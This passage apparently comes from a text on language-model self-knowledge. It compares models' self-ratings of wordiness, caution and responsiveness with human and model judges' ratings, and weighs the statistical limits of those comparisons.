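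The SOKA model predicts that self-ratings should be more accurate on neutral traits than on evaluative ones, and two of Contreras's five traits fit that prediction. Self-ratings correlated .40 with human ratings for wordiness and −.14 for caution, even though the raters agreed more about caution than about any other trait. Contreras suggests that training pushes models more strongly to describe themselves as careful than as brief. With 25 models, however, the interval for the wordiness correlation ran from −.18 to .70, and self-rated wordiness correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

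Three language models also rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. On a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, roughly being a good assistant, self-ratings correlated .53 with these judges' ratings and .18 with people's. Friends may agree with a person's self-ratings because they have heard her describe herself, but these judges had not seen the self-ratings. The judges and the models they rated may have learned similar ideas of a good assistant in training. The difference between the correlations was barely significant (p = .04), and it was one of several comparisons.

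None of these studies tested a good counterpart to the traits that people judge best in themselves. Nadia knows more than her colleagues about how much she worries because they can't see most of it. Blandfort and Pawar, like Contreras, tested models only on behavior that people or programs can observe and score.
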